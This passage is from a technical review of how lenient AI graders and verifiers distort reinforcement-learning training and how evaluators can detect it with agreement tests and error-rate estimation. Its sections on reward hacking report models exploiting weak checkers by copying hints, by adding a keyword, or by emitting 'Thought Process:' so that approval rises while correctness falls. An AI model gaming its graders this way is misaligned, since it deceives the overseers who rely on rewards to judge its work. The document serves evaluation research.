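Sampling several answers to each question is already routine in reinforcement learning, so the data for this check often exist. The method mentioned in the first section, which compares each output's reward with the group's average, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Rad and colleagues describe four steps. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the grader gives each answer a reward, here 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage:

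advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Finally, it adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the example, seven of eight answers earned a reward, so the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each approved answer has an advantage of +0.38, and the one rejected answer, 39, has an advantage of −2.65. The update therefore reinforces each sample of 41 or 40 as strongly as each sample of 42. If 42 is right, a perfect grader's rewards would have produced an advantage of +1 for the four right answers and −1 for the other four.

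If the grader had approved the 39 as well, every reward would equal the average and every advantage would be zero. The group would then teach the model nothing about which answers are better. (The model may still change a little, because many versions of GRPO also penalise it for drifting from its starting point.)

A lenient grader produces more of these fully approved groups, which makes their share worth tracking. But a better model produces more of them too. Suppose each answer has the same independent chance of being good. With eight answers per group, the expected share of fully approved groups is p⁸, where p is the approval rate. For a perfect grader and for the hypothetical grader A (TAR 0.95, FAR 0.70), this gives:

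| True pass rate θ | Perfect grader | Grader A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 54% |

A rise from 27% to 50% could come from a change in the grader, a better model, or easier prompts. Differences in difficulty between problems also strongly affect how many groups are fully approved. If a model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, a perfect grader would fully approve 60% of its groups.

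When a question has only one right answer, the evaluator can learn more by checking whether the answers in a fully approved group agree. If they differ, at least one is wrong, and the grader has approved every wrong answer in the group, so its FAR on that question is 100%. If they agree, they could all be right or all be wrong. A growing share of fully approved groups with conflicting answers is therefore much stronger evidence of leniency than a growing share of fully approved groups in general.

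Fully rejected groups also have no advantages, and they need a separate count. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) sampled eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under four rule-based checkers, all eight answers received the same reward in 65% to 67% of the groups. The checkers approved about a quarter of the answers, so at most about a quarter of the groups were fully approved and at least 38% were fully rejected. In a partial run with a larger model, a slightly smaller share of groups had mixed rewards, which Xin attributes to the model solving more problems outright.

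The evaluator should record these shares before the training program discards or enlarges any groups. Some programs discard groups with identical rewards. Others collect more answers, as in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), where each group starts with four answers and grows until the rewards differ or it reaches eight. An evaluator who counted only the final groups would underestimate how often the grader had approved every answer in a group.

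### Errors shared within a group

Averaging over a group of answers dilutes the grader's mistakes only if those mistakes are fairly independent. The correlation of 0.53 mentioned in the first section (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56) comes from Xin's study. At that correlation, eight answers count as about 1.7 independent ones.

The correlation depended on the form of the answer:

| Form of the answer | Correlation within a group |
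|---|---|
| Units or percent signs | about 0 |
| Stray spaces | 0.09 |
| Fractions | 0.47 |
| Intervals and pairs of numbers | 0.66 |
| Square roots | 0.69 |

This makes sense if a checker makes mistakes on square roots, for example, since eight answers to one problem will often all contain a square root. Several checkers might not help much, because the dependence is between answers to the same prompt.

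The correlation of 0.53 is at best suggestive for leniency tests. Xin studied rule-based checkers, not language-model judges, and the errors she studied include false rejections, the usual mistake of such checkers. The calculation did not use her human labels, which covered only 5,556 of the roughly 200,000 answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the correlation comes from the checkers rather than from the difficulty of the problems.

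Grading errors may do less direct damage in training when they affect every answer in a group than when they affect only some. If a grader wrongly approves all eight answers, the group has no effect, but if it wrongly approves three and correctly rejects five, those three get a positive advantage.

### Test suites that approve the same wrong programs every time

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* shows how this works with unit tests that people actually use. A wrong program that passes a weak set of tests once will pass it every time, so repeated sampling never averages the error away. The study examined how these false approvals affect a model during training, with its main hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance.

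*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two versions of the same training run. Both trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python tasks with GRPO, using groups of eight, for 400 steps and with five random seeds. One version rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. The other used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. But on new tasks, the model trained with the stricter tests was only 0.20 points better. The upper 95% bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the preset margin.

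The reward therefore overstated the model's performance by about eight points, although the weak tests did little measurable harm to what it learned. The experiment covers only small models and short runs. A follow-up with two other small models, run for 800 steps, also found no growth in false approvals, but it could easily have missed a modest increase for one of them.

The lack of growth is a little surprising, because the weak tests did reward wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the stricter ones, so all the positive advantage went to apparently wrong programs. Some of those programs may have been correct, because only about half of the false approvals went to programs that were actually wrong (see the first section). The rest mostly came from faults in the stricter tests, such as inputs that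 the task did not allow.

The wrong programs were probably mistakes that the model already made before training. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output under the same filter. The task with the most wrong programs had 55, all different, so the model was not repeating a learned trick. When right and wrong programs passed in the same group, they received the same advantage, so the reward did not favor the wrong ones.

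Developers can find most of these weak spots before training. The researchers sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the stricter ones. This share predicted where false approvals would occur in training (rank correlation 0.80). On tasks flagged by this measure, 46% of the rewarded programs were false approvals, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would have removed about half of the false approvals.

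### Why the sign of J matters

As the first section explained, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that training improves a model when J is positive, degrades it when J is negative and has no direction when J is zero. The reason lies in the average advantages. In a large group, the average reward is close to the approval rate p. A good answer earns an average reward of TAR and a bad one earns FAR, so their average advantages are (TAR − p)/σ and (FAR − p)/σ, where σ = √(p(1 − p)). The difference between them is

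(TAR − FAR)/σ = J/σ

At a true pass rate of 0.60, grader A gives good answers an average advantage of +0.28 and bad ones −0.42. The difference is 0.70, compared with 2.04 for a perfect grader, so training with grader A still pushes the model toward good answers, but about a third as strongly.

A grader that approves 80% of polished wrong answers and 70% of plainly written right ones would have a negative J. Zhang and Martinez's judges, described in the previous section, did sometimes have a J of zero or below on hard questions when they had no reference answer.

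In the simplest version of the theory, the share of bad answers b changes at the rate

db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

where η sets the size of the training steps. By Rad and colleagues' estimate, a J of 0.5 means that training takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. The last factor slows learning when nearly all the answers are good or nearly all are bad. If the model never produces a good answer, b is 1 and training cannot improve it, however accurate the grader.

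Some of the evidence supports this well. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes TAR 0.6, FAR 0.4 and J 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. Reversing half the rewards made J zero, and the model learned nothing.

Other results fit less well. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30% of rewards reversed, although J was still 0.4. The kind of error also matters. In Rad and colleagues' own experiments with J fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Slower learning can also lead to a permanently worse result if training steps are limited or the model is penalized for drifting from the original.

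A more serious limitation is the assumption that the grader's errors are random among answers of equal quality. Real graders are more likely to approve some wrong answers than others, and a model can learn to produce those. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment with a checker that approved any wrong answer containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. When the checker approved such answers only half the time, the model did not exploit the flaw.

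Language-model judges have caused similar collapses. One judge tended to approve responses that only sounded like the start of reasoning, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Anyone who reads a few approved outputs can easily notice these failures, but a model that learned to write plausible wrong solutions would be much harder to catch.

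### When approval rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, follow three quantities through training. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from an automatic check.) Acceptance is the approval rate p. Correctness is the share of all outputs that are right, or θ. The hacked share, q, is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, whether or not the model was in any sense trying to fool the grader. They assume that the grader approves every correct output, which gives

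correctness = p(1 − q)

Correctness can fall while acceptance rises, if the hacked share of accepted answers grows enough. For example, if acceptance goes from 70% to 80% while the hacked share goes from 40% to 50%, correctness falls from 42% to 40%, even though the reward rises by 10 points.

Moya and colleagues produced an extreme case with a very small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table. The checker tested only the last pair of the final answer. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last pair was correct and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the averages over five runs had changed as follows. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

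| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correctness | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share | 56.2% | 97.8% |
| FAR | 56% | 99% |
| J | 0.44 | 0.01 |

(The hacked share and the FAR were almost equal at the start only because 69.5% of outputs were accepted and 69.5% were wrong.)

J was well above zero at the start, so under the simple theory the model should have improved. The theory failed because the false approvals weren't random. The checker always rejected an answer with the wrong last pair, but it always approved a copied hint. It couldn't distinguish copied hints from correct answers, so J for copied hints was zero throughout. As training removed the mistakes that the checker could detect, copied hints made up a growing share of the wrong answers and the overall FAR rose, although the checker had not changed. An overall J above zero is therefore reassuring only if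 J is also above zero for each kind of mistake the model is likely to make.

The case is artificial because the researchers had already trained the model on examples of copied hints, and more of its answers were accepted mistakes (39%) than correct (30.5%) when GRPO began. The starting mix can affect whether correctness rises or falls during training. In their simulations with a small neural network, two-thirds of the outputs were accepted at the start. With an initial hacked share of 10%, correctness rose along with acceptance. With 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout.

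This is partly because accepted mistakes contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so common ones tend to reinforce themselves. Moya and colleagues identify a second effect, which can work in either direction. Changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make accepted mistakes more likely than correct answers. In the digit task, for example, learning to produce the right last pair could also make copying the hint more likely.

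Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that if several correct solutions receive the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. A wrong answer that always gets approved could presumably displace the others in the same way if it started out most common. Once the model settled on that answer, it would stop giving incompatible answers, and the check for them would become less effective. The check is probably most useful early in training, while the answers still vary.

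### What is visible without labels

Only some of these quantities are visible to someone who has the training record but no trusted labels:

| Quantity | What it takes to see it |
|---|---|
| Approval rate | Verdicts |
| Share of fully approved groups | Verdicts |
| Minimum number of false approvals | Verdicts and answers, for questions with one right answer |
| Correctness, hacked share, FAR and J | Trusted labels |
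| Correlation between errors in a group | Trusted labels |

Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the record can overcome this problem in general. Two versions of a training run could use the same grader, with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so the model receives the same rewards and changes in the same way. The two records therefore have the same probability distribution, and any alarm based on them would go off equally often in both.

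The incompatible-answers check is consistent with this proof because it uses a fact from outside the record, that the question has only one right answer. If a grader has approved both 41 and 42, that fact rules out the version in which every accepted answer is correct. The proof still applies to questions with many acceptable answers, such as requests for an essay or a program.

Most tasks therefore require labels, and these must be labels of the model's current outputs, because error rates measured before training may no longer hold. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward.

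A modest number of labels can be enough. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues labelled the true quality of a random quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, and used these labels to steer the updates away from accepted mistakes. Correctness rose to 95%, compared with 97% when they labelled every accepted answer and 2% when they labelled none. Larger models and messier tasks would probably need more labels, especially if people disagree about which answers are right.

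## Testing several graders by their agreement, without labels

When two graders mark the same outputs, their disagreements show the minimum number of mistakes they made between them, even if nobody knows which outputs are good. If one grader approves an output and the other rejects it, exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 100 outputs. Together they made at least 30 mistakes, so one of them made at least 15 and is at most 85% accurate. This requires no assumptions about the graders, but it doesn't show which one made the mistakes, or whether they were false approvals or false rejections.

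### Alarms based on logic alone

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into a test. The user sets a minimum requirement, such as being right on more than half of the good outputs and more than half of the bad ones. A program then checks whether any possible set of correct labels would let every grader meet the requirement. If none would, at least one grader falls short.

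The basic version needs only whole-number counts. Suppose a grader approves A of Q outputs, and an unknown number G of the outputs are good. Let g be the number of good outputs it approves and f the number of bad ones. Then

g + f = A, with 0 ≤ g ≤ G and 0 ≤ f ≤ Q − G

The requirement adds that g > G/2 and f < (Q − G)/2. These constraints are all linear, so standard software can check for every G from 0 to Q whether each grader has values of g and f that fit. For approve-or-reject verdicts and this requirement, they reduce to

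2A − Q < G < 2A

Each grader's approval count therefore limits G to a range, and the alarm goes off if the ranges have no value in common.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, applied an earlier version to three models that graded another model's answers to 281 multistep arithmetic problems. The last two columns below come from the true labels, which the alarm does not use.

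| Grader | Answers approved | Right answers there must be | TAR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 135 | fewer than 270 | 77% | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 254 | more than 227 | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47 | fewer than 94 | 48% | 11% |

No number is both above 227 and below 94, so Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo cannot both meet the requirement. In fact, neither did. Mistral approved 89% of the wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo approved slightly less than half of the right ones. The alarm alone could not show which of them was lenient, but an evaluator who knew that at most half of the answers were right could have concluded that Mistral had failed the requirement.

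An alarm of this kind is never false if the search is complete. If all the graders met the requirement, the true labels would be among the possibilities, and the program would find them. The result doesn't depend on chance, because it concerns only these outputs, not the graders' behaviour on future ones.

The search must be complete, however, and one published example seems to fail this condition. Corrada-Emmanuel reports an alarm for two graders that compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. Each grader was required to be right more than half the time on each of the three options. Suppose the correct choices were exactly those of the grader that preferred the second answer 18 times. That grader would be perfect, and by the paper's counts the other would be right on 3 of 4, 10 of 18 and 3 of 3. Both would meet the requirement, so there should have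 been no alarm.

### Using joint verdicts

Approval totals don't show which outputs each grader approved, so two graders can have the same totals but never agree on an individual output. Corrada-Emmanuel also describes a stronger version of the test that can expose such a pair by using the graders' joint verdicts on each output.

In the hypothetical example from the section on comparing graders, X approved 435 of 500 outputs and Y approved 395, including 15 that X rejected. Based on these totals alone, both graders could meet a requirement of at least 90% TAR and at most 10% FAR if 430 of the outputs were good.

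The joint verdicts rule this out. At least 0.9G of Y's approvals must be right, so at most 395 − 0.9G are wrong. X can have approved at most 0.1(500 − G) bad outputs, so it rejected at most 0.9G − 385 good ones. These two limits add up to 10 for any G. But each of the 15 outputs that only Y approved is either a false approval by Y or a false rejection by X. At least one grader therefore misses the requirement.

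### Why shared leniency raises no alarm

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) emphasises in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that disagreement between graders can rule out some combinations of error rates, but full agreement rules out none. If two graders approve the same 85 of 100 outputs, both could be perfect, because those 85 could be the only good ones. But the same verdicts are also possible if only 60 of the outputs are good, in which case both graders have approved at least 25 bad ones.

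The test can miss leniency even when graders do not agree completely. In the arithmetic example, it raises no alarm for Claude Haiku and Mistral Large as a pair, because both would meet the requirement if between 228 and 269 answers were right, although only 44 were. Without GPT-4 Turbo, the test would have missed a grader that approved 89% of wrong answers.

Adding a strict grader to a lenient panel can help, since each new grader adds constraints and can only make an alarm more likely. But the alarm may then go off because the new grader rejects too many good outputs.

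An alarm can also mean that the task is at fault. It shows only that no set of labels lets every grader meet the requirement, and the reason could be that some outputs have no clearly correct label. Corrada-Emmanuel compares these tests to smoke alarms, which warn of a problem without identifying its cause. He also suggests treating a doubtful answer key as one more grader. If adding it sets off the alarm, the key or at least one of the graders must be wrong.

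### Estimating error rates from agreement

Estimating FAR, rather than just ruling out some combinations, requires assumptions about how the graders' mistakes are related. The usual one is conditional independence. If it holds, two graders approve the same outputs more often than chance only because both respond to quality:

(share both approve) − p_X·p_Y = θ(1 − θ)·J_X·J_Y

where p is each grader's approval rate and J its acceptance gap.

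Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known method, for doctors whose assessments had no known right answer. Applied to AI graders, it works as follows:

1. Make an initial guess at the probability that each output is good, such as the share of graders that approve it.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to estimate θ and each grader's TAR and FAR.
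3. Use the new error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 starts from the odds θ/(1 − θ) and multiplies them by TAR/FAR for each grader that approves the output and by (1 − TAR)/(1 − FAR) for each one that rejects it. A lenient grader has a high FAR, so its approval raises the odds only a little. This is the same kind of model as the one for repeated calls to a single grader, with different graders in place of the calls.

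With n graders there are 2ⁿ − 1 independent proportions of verdict patterns and 2n + 1 unknowns. Three graders give seven of each, just enough to solve for the unknowns. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out that the exact solution can contain impossible values, which would be a sign that the assumption is wrong.

The method has no valid solution on the paper's own arithmetic data. GPT-4 Turbo approved the same answers as each of the other two graders more often than chance would predict. Under conditional independence, Claude Haiku and Mistral Large should then also have had more joint approvals than chance would predict. They jointly approved 120 answers, when chance would give about 122. That shortfall is small enough to be noise, so it doesn't prove that the errors were dependent. The method failed because Mistral's J was only 0.09, which means its verdicts contained almost no information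 about quality. The method can therefore fail on a grader that approves nearly everything, which is the kind a leniency test is most needed to detect.

### Two graders and two populations

When two graders mark one set of outputs, their verdicts give only three independent proportions, too few to estimate five unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying the same two tests to two populations with different rates of disease. For graders, the populations could be outputs from a strong model and a weak one. Together they give six proportions for six unknowns: the two true pass rates, θ₁ and θ₂, and a TAR and an FAR for each grader.

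In an invented example, graders X and Y give these verdicts:

| | Both approve | Only X approves | Only Y approves | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 70% | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Population 2 | 39% | 23% | 9% | 29% |

X's approval rate is 84% in population 1 and 62% in population 2, while Y's is 76% and 48%. A grader's approval rate changes by its J times the change in θ. If D is θ₁ − θ₂, then J_X·D = 0.22 and J_Y·D = 0.28, so J_X·J_Y·D² = 0.0616.

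The next step is to calculate how far joint approvals exceed chance. The excess is 0.70 − 0.84 × 0.76 = 0.0616 in population 1 and 0.39 − 0.62 × 0.48 = 0.0924 in population 2. Each of these equals θ(1 − θ)·J_X·J_Y, so dividing them by J_X·J_Y·D² removes the graders from the equations:

θ₁(1 − θ₁) = D² and θ₂(1 − θ₂) = 1.5·D²

The solution is θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₂ = 0.4, which gives D = 0.4, J_X = 0.55 and J_Y = 0.70. Without labelling any outputs, the evaluator can then calculate X's FAR as 0.84 − 0.55 × 0.8, or 40%, and Y's as 0.76 − 0.70 × 0.8, or 20%.

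The result depends on four assumptions:

- The graders' verdicts are conditionally independent in both populations.
- Each grader has the same TAR and the same FAR in both populations.
- The two true pass rates differ. If they are close, D is small and noise in the approval rates has a large effect.
- Good outputs are more likely to be approved than bad ones. Otherwise θ₁ = 0.2 and θ₂ = 0.6 would fit equally well.

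The assumption that each grader has the same error rates on both models' answers is doubtful if the strong model's mistakes are more convincing than the weak model's. The method also uses all six proportions to estimate the six unknowns, so the data can't test the assumptions unless the estimates turn out to be impossible.

### How shared mistakes hide leniency

Now suppose that X and Y have the same error rates as before but tend to approve the same bad outputs. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve 8% of the bad outputs (0.4 × 0.2). Let the figure be 16% instead, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.41 between their verdicts on bad outputs. Each grader's approval rate stays the same, but the share that both approve rises to 71.6% in population 1 and 43.8% in population 2. The Hui–Walter method then gives these estimates:

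| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, population 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Pass rate, population 2 | 40% | 50% |
| FAR of X | 40% | 29% |
| FAR of Y | 20% | 5% |

The method attributes all agreement beyond chance to quality, so it counts as good some of the bad outputs that both graders approved. With a tolerance of 10%, Y would pass the test even though its true FAR is twice the limit. The estimates look plausible and fit the data perfectly, so nothing would alert the evaluator to the error. In the extreme case, two graders with identical verdicts would both appear to have an FAR of zero.

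Dawid and Skene's method is open to the same bias when the graders on a panel share false approvals.

### Evidence that graders share mistakes

A correlation of 0.41 is a realistic choice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label from 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

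The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, whereas a simulation with the same error rates but independent mistakes predicted 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9% of them. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a majority vote, at 70.7%.

Ambiguity does not explain all of the correlation, though some of these errors may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed about many of the pairs. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. The correlation also remained within each of the three correct labels, which matters because conditional independence concerns mistakes on items with the same true label.

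Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and averaged 0.39 across families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied judges that chose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

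Stronger judges were more accurate but shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading models and five open ones was equivalent to 3.8, because the two groups had few mistakes in common. Even so, its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

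A low average correlation can also be misleading. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of the pairs. They chose pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favoured the response that the reversal would make wrong. Majority decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. By the usual formula, the panel would seem to have more independent judges than before. Because the label changes were artificial, the experiment does not show how often such failures occur naturally.

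Neither study used judges that only approve or reject single outputs, so the correlations may differ for that task. Still, the studies give little reason to assume independence without checking it on labelled data.

### Adding dependence to the model

One response is to add terms for shared mistakes to the model. With two graders and two populations, this could add two unknowns, one for how the graders' verdicts are related on good outputs and one for how they are related on bad outputs. The evaluator would then have eight unknowns and still only six proportions to estimate them from, so they would need further assumptions or prior estimates.

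The estimated FARs depend heavily on those choices. In the example above, graders with FARs of 40% and 20% that share mistakes produce verdicts in exactly the same proportions as independent graders with FARs of about 29% and 5%, so collecting more outputs would not help tell the two cases apart.

More graders provide more information, but the estimates of their error rates can still be biased. Albert and Dodd (2004) studied latent class models for medical tests in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. They found that assuming the wrong form of dependence between tests can bias the estimated error rates, and that with only a few tests, standard checks of fit may not distinguish the right form from a wrong one.

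### Bounds without independence

A more cautious response is to drop the independence assumption and accept a range instead of a single estimate. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove that without further restrictions, any value of θ is consistent with the verdicts, however many graders and outputs there are. This is because all the graders could be approving for reasons unrelated to quality. Assuming that good outputs receive at least as many approvals as bad ones does not help, because the two groups could still receive equally many.

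Outside information about the graders' error rates does help. If earlier labelled data show that a grader's TAR is at least a and its FAR is at most F, then

(p − F)/(1 − F) ≤ θ ≤ p/a

The evaluator calculates a range from each grader and keeps only the part where all the ranges overlap. This overlap is valid no matter how strongly the graders' mistakes are correlated.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with 1,000 chatbot responses. Experts had judged 65% of them toxic. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% as toxic, including 79.5% of the toxic responses and 12.9% of the others. The formula gives a toxic share between 50% and 71%. Allowing for sampling error in GPT-4's error rates widens the range to between 47% and 74%. Adding the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 did not narrow the range, because both were less accurate than GPT-4.

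The range widened from 50–71% to 35–73% when the researchers replaced each model's separate verdicts with a count of how many models labelled each response as toxic, because the count gave a vote from GPT-4 no more weight than one from Claude-2.

These are bounds on θ, not on FAR, but an evaluator can combine them with the lower bound on FAR from the section on outputs of known quality. Suppose a trusted grader approves 50% of a set, and labelled data show that its TAR is at least 0.90. Then θ is at most 0.50/0.90, or 56%. If a new grader approves 85% of the same set, its FAR is at least

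(0.85 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 66%

leaving aside sampling error. The two graders may share any number of mistakes. The important assumption is that the trusted grader's TAR on this set really is at least 0.90, which may be false if the new outputs differ from those used to measure it.

### Minority veto

A minority veto can also make a panel stricter, without estimates of the graders' error rates. The panel rejects an output as soon as a small number of graders reject it, even if most approve. This suits graders that rarely reject good outputs, because each rejection is stronger evidence than an approval.

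The four-vote veto that Jain and colleagues tested on their judges of code feedback, described earlier, caught more of the invalid feedback than a majority vote did, but shared mistakes limited the benefit. Suppose 14 independent judges each reject 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback, the limits that Jain and colleagues give for most of their judges. The binomial formula then gives these rejection rates:

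| | Independent judges | Actual panel |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid feedback rejected by majority vote | 4% | 19% |
| Invalid feedback rejected by four-vote veto | 48% | 31% |
| Valid feedback rejected by four-vote veto | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The comparison is rough because the real judges were not identical, but it suggests that they tended to reject the same items. Most judges rejected some of the same invalid feedback, and nearly all of them approved much of the rest, which limits how many mistakes a veto can catch.

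The number of rejections required for a veto also matters. If a single rejection were enough, 14 independent judges that each reject 4% of valid feedback would together reject 44% of it. A veto therefore needs human labels for setup, though not for daily use.

Missing verdicts had little effect on the veto, which gave it a practical advantage over the majority rule. About 10% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unusable at first. The majority rule required eight approvals, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. Across the six models with human labels, the rule's largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback was 14.8 percentage points before the data was repaired and 4.8 points afterward. The veto counted only actual rejections, so it gave similar results before and after the repairs, and its largest error was 2.8 points.

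Jain and colleagues reduced the largest error further, to 1.2 points, by estimating the judges' error rates and the quality of each model's feedback together. Their method assumes that each judge has the same TAR and FAR for every model's feedback, much as Hui and Walter assume equal error rates across populations. But it uses only approval rates, not which items the judges agreed on. A high approval rate can come from a lenient judge or from good feedback, so the method also needs human labels for some of the models, five in this case.

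## When the tests are valid for an evaluation set

The tests in the previous sections can give a precise but wrong answer if the evaluation set breaks their assumptions. A false approval rate (FAR) measured on one set of outputs applies to another only if the two sets contain a similar mix of mistakes. For example, Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases raised Llama-3-70B's average FAR to 80.6%. This is a useful warning for someone who plans to train a model against this grader, because training may lead the model to produce such outputs, but it is a poor estimate of how often the grader approves ordinary mistakes.

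An evaluator should therefore decide which outputs the conclusion is about and draw a random sample of those. If that is impossible, comparing the tasks, lengths and source models of the available sample with those of outputs from ordinary use will reveal the more obvious differences.

### Outputs that the grader has already selected

A sample can be unrepresentative because the same grader has already filtered it. For example, best-of-n selection, described in the first section, returns only the highest-scoring of n answers. Suppose a model can't solve a certain kind of problem, so all its answers are wrong, and the grader approves 10% of them. If the system generates eight independent answers, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The highest-scoring answer passes whenever any of the eight does, so an evaluator who collected only the returned answers would measure an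 FAR of 57% instead of 10%.

Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators. The grader approves 10% of the wrong answers it reads, while the whole system returns an approved wrong answer to 57% of these problems. To measure the first rate, the evaluator needs the rejected candidates as well as the winners.

Some systems instead generate answers until the grader approves one. The grader has approved every returned answer, so these answers can't show how many bad ones it rejects. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) points out that, with unlimited attempts, the share of returned answers that are correct approaches the grader's precision (the share of its approvals that are right). The hypothetical grader A from the first section has a precision of 67%, which further attempts would not raise.

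*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows mathematically that approvals after many rejections are especially suspect. Suppose a model answers half of the problems correctly 80% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. On both halves, the grader approves 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Attempt that receives the first approval | Share of these approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| First | 13% |
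| Fourth | 76% |
| Eighth | 84% |

The grader's FAR stays at 10%, but the share of wrong approvals rises because easy problems drop out after a few attempts and hard ones remain. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programs checked by human-written unit tests. It calculated that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy is to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing is free.

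Filtering also changes the FAR itself when the evaluator calls the same grader again. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains that the bad outputs that pass one check are mostly those that the grader tends to approve. From his formulas, the FAR on a second call, among bad outputs that passed the first, is

FAR₂ = FAR + ρ(1 − FAR)

where ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same bad output. With an FAR of 0.30 and a ρ of 0.30, this gives 0.51. In Han's example, half of the outputs are good to begin with and the grader never rejects a good one. If a system requires five approvals, 95.3% of the outputs it returns are good, whereas a calculation that assumed independence would predict 99.8%. He tested the theory only on simulated data.

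Labels can also come from an unrepresentative subset of cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes this problem in medicine, where surgery gives an informative diagnosis but the nodules that surgeons remove are not typical of all nodules. An AI developer has the same problem if people review only the outputs that a grader has approved. Every bad output they find will be a false approval, so the measured FAR will be 100% for any grader.

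Evaluators who used one set of outputs to choose a grader need fresh outputs to test it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that repeatedly generate candidates, score them on a small set of items and keep the best. After 19 rounds, the scores on that set overstated the true improvement by an average of 1.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the size of the set. A developer who tries ten grading prompts and keeps the one with the lowest FAR should expect a similar error.

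### Error rates that change with the output

Even a fixed grader can have different FARs in different uses. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem a spectrum effect. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) defines this as a difference in a test's sensitivity or specificity between kinds of patient. In the paper's data on 1,781 women, the accuracy of cervical smear tests varied with age, study setting and the result of a virus test.

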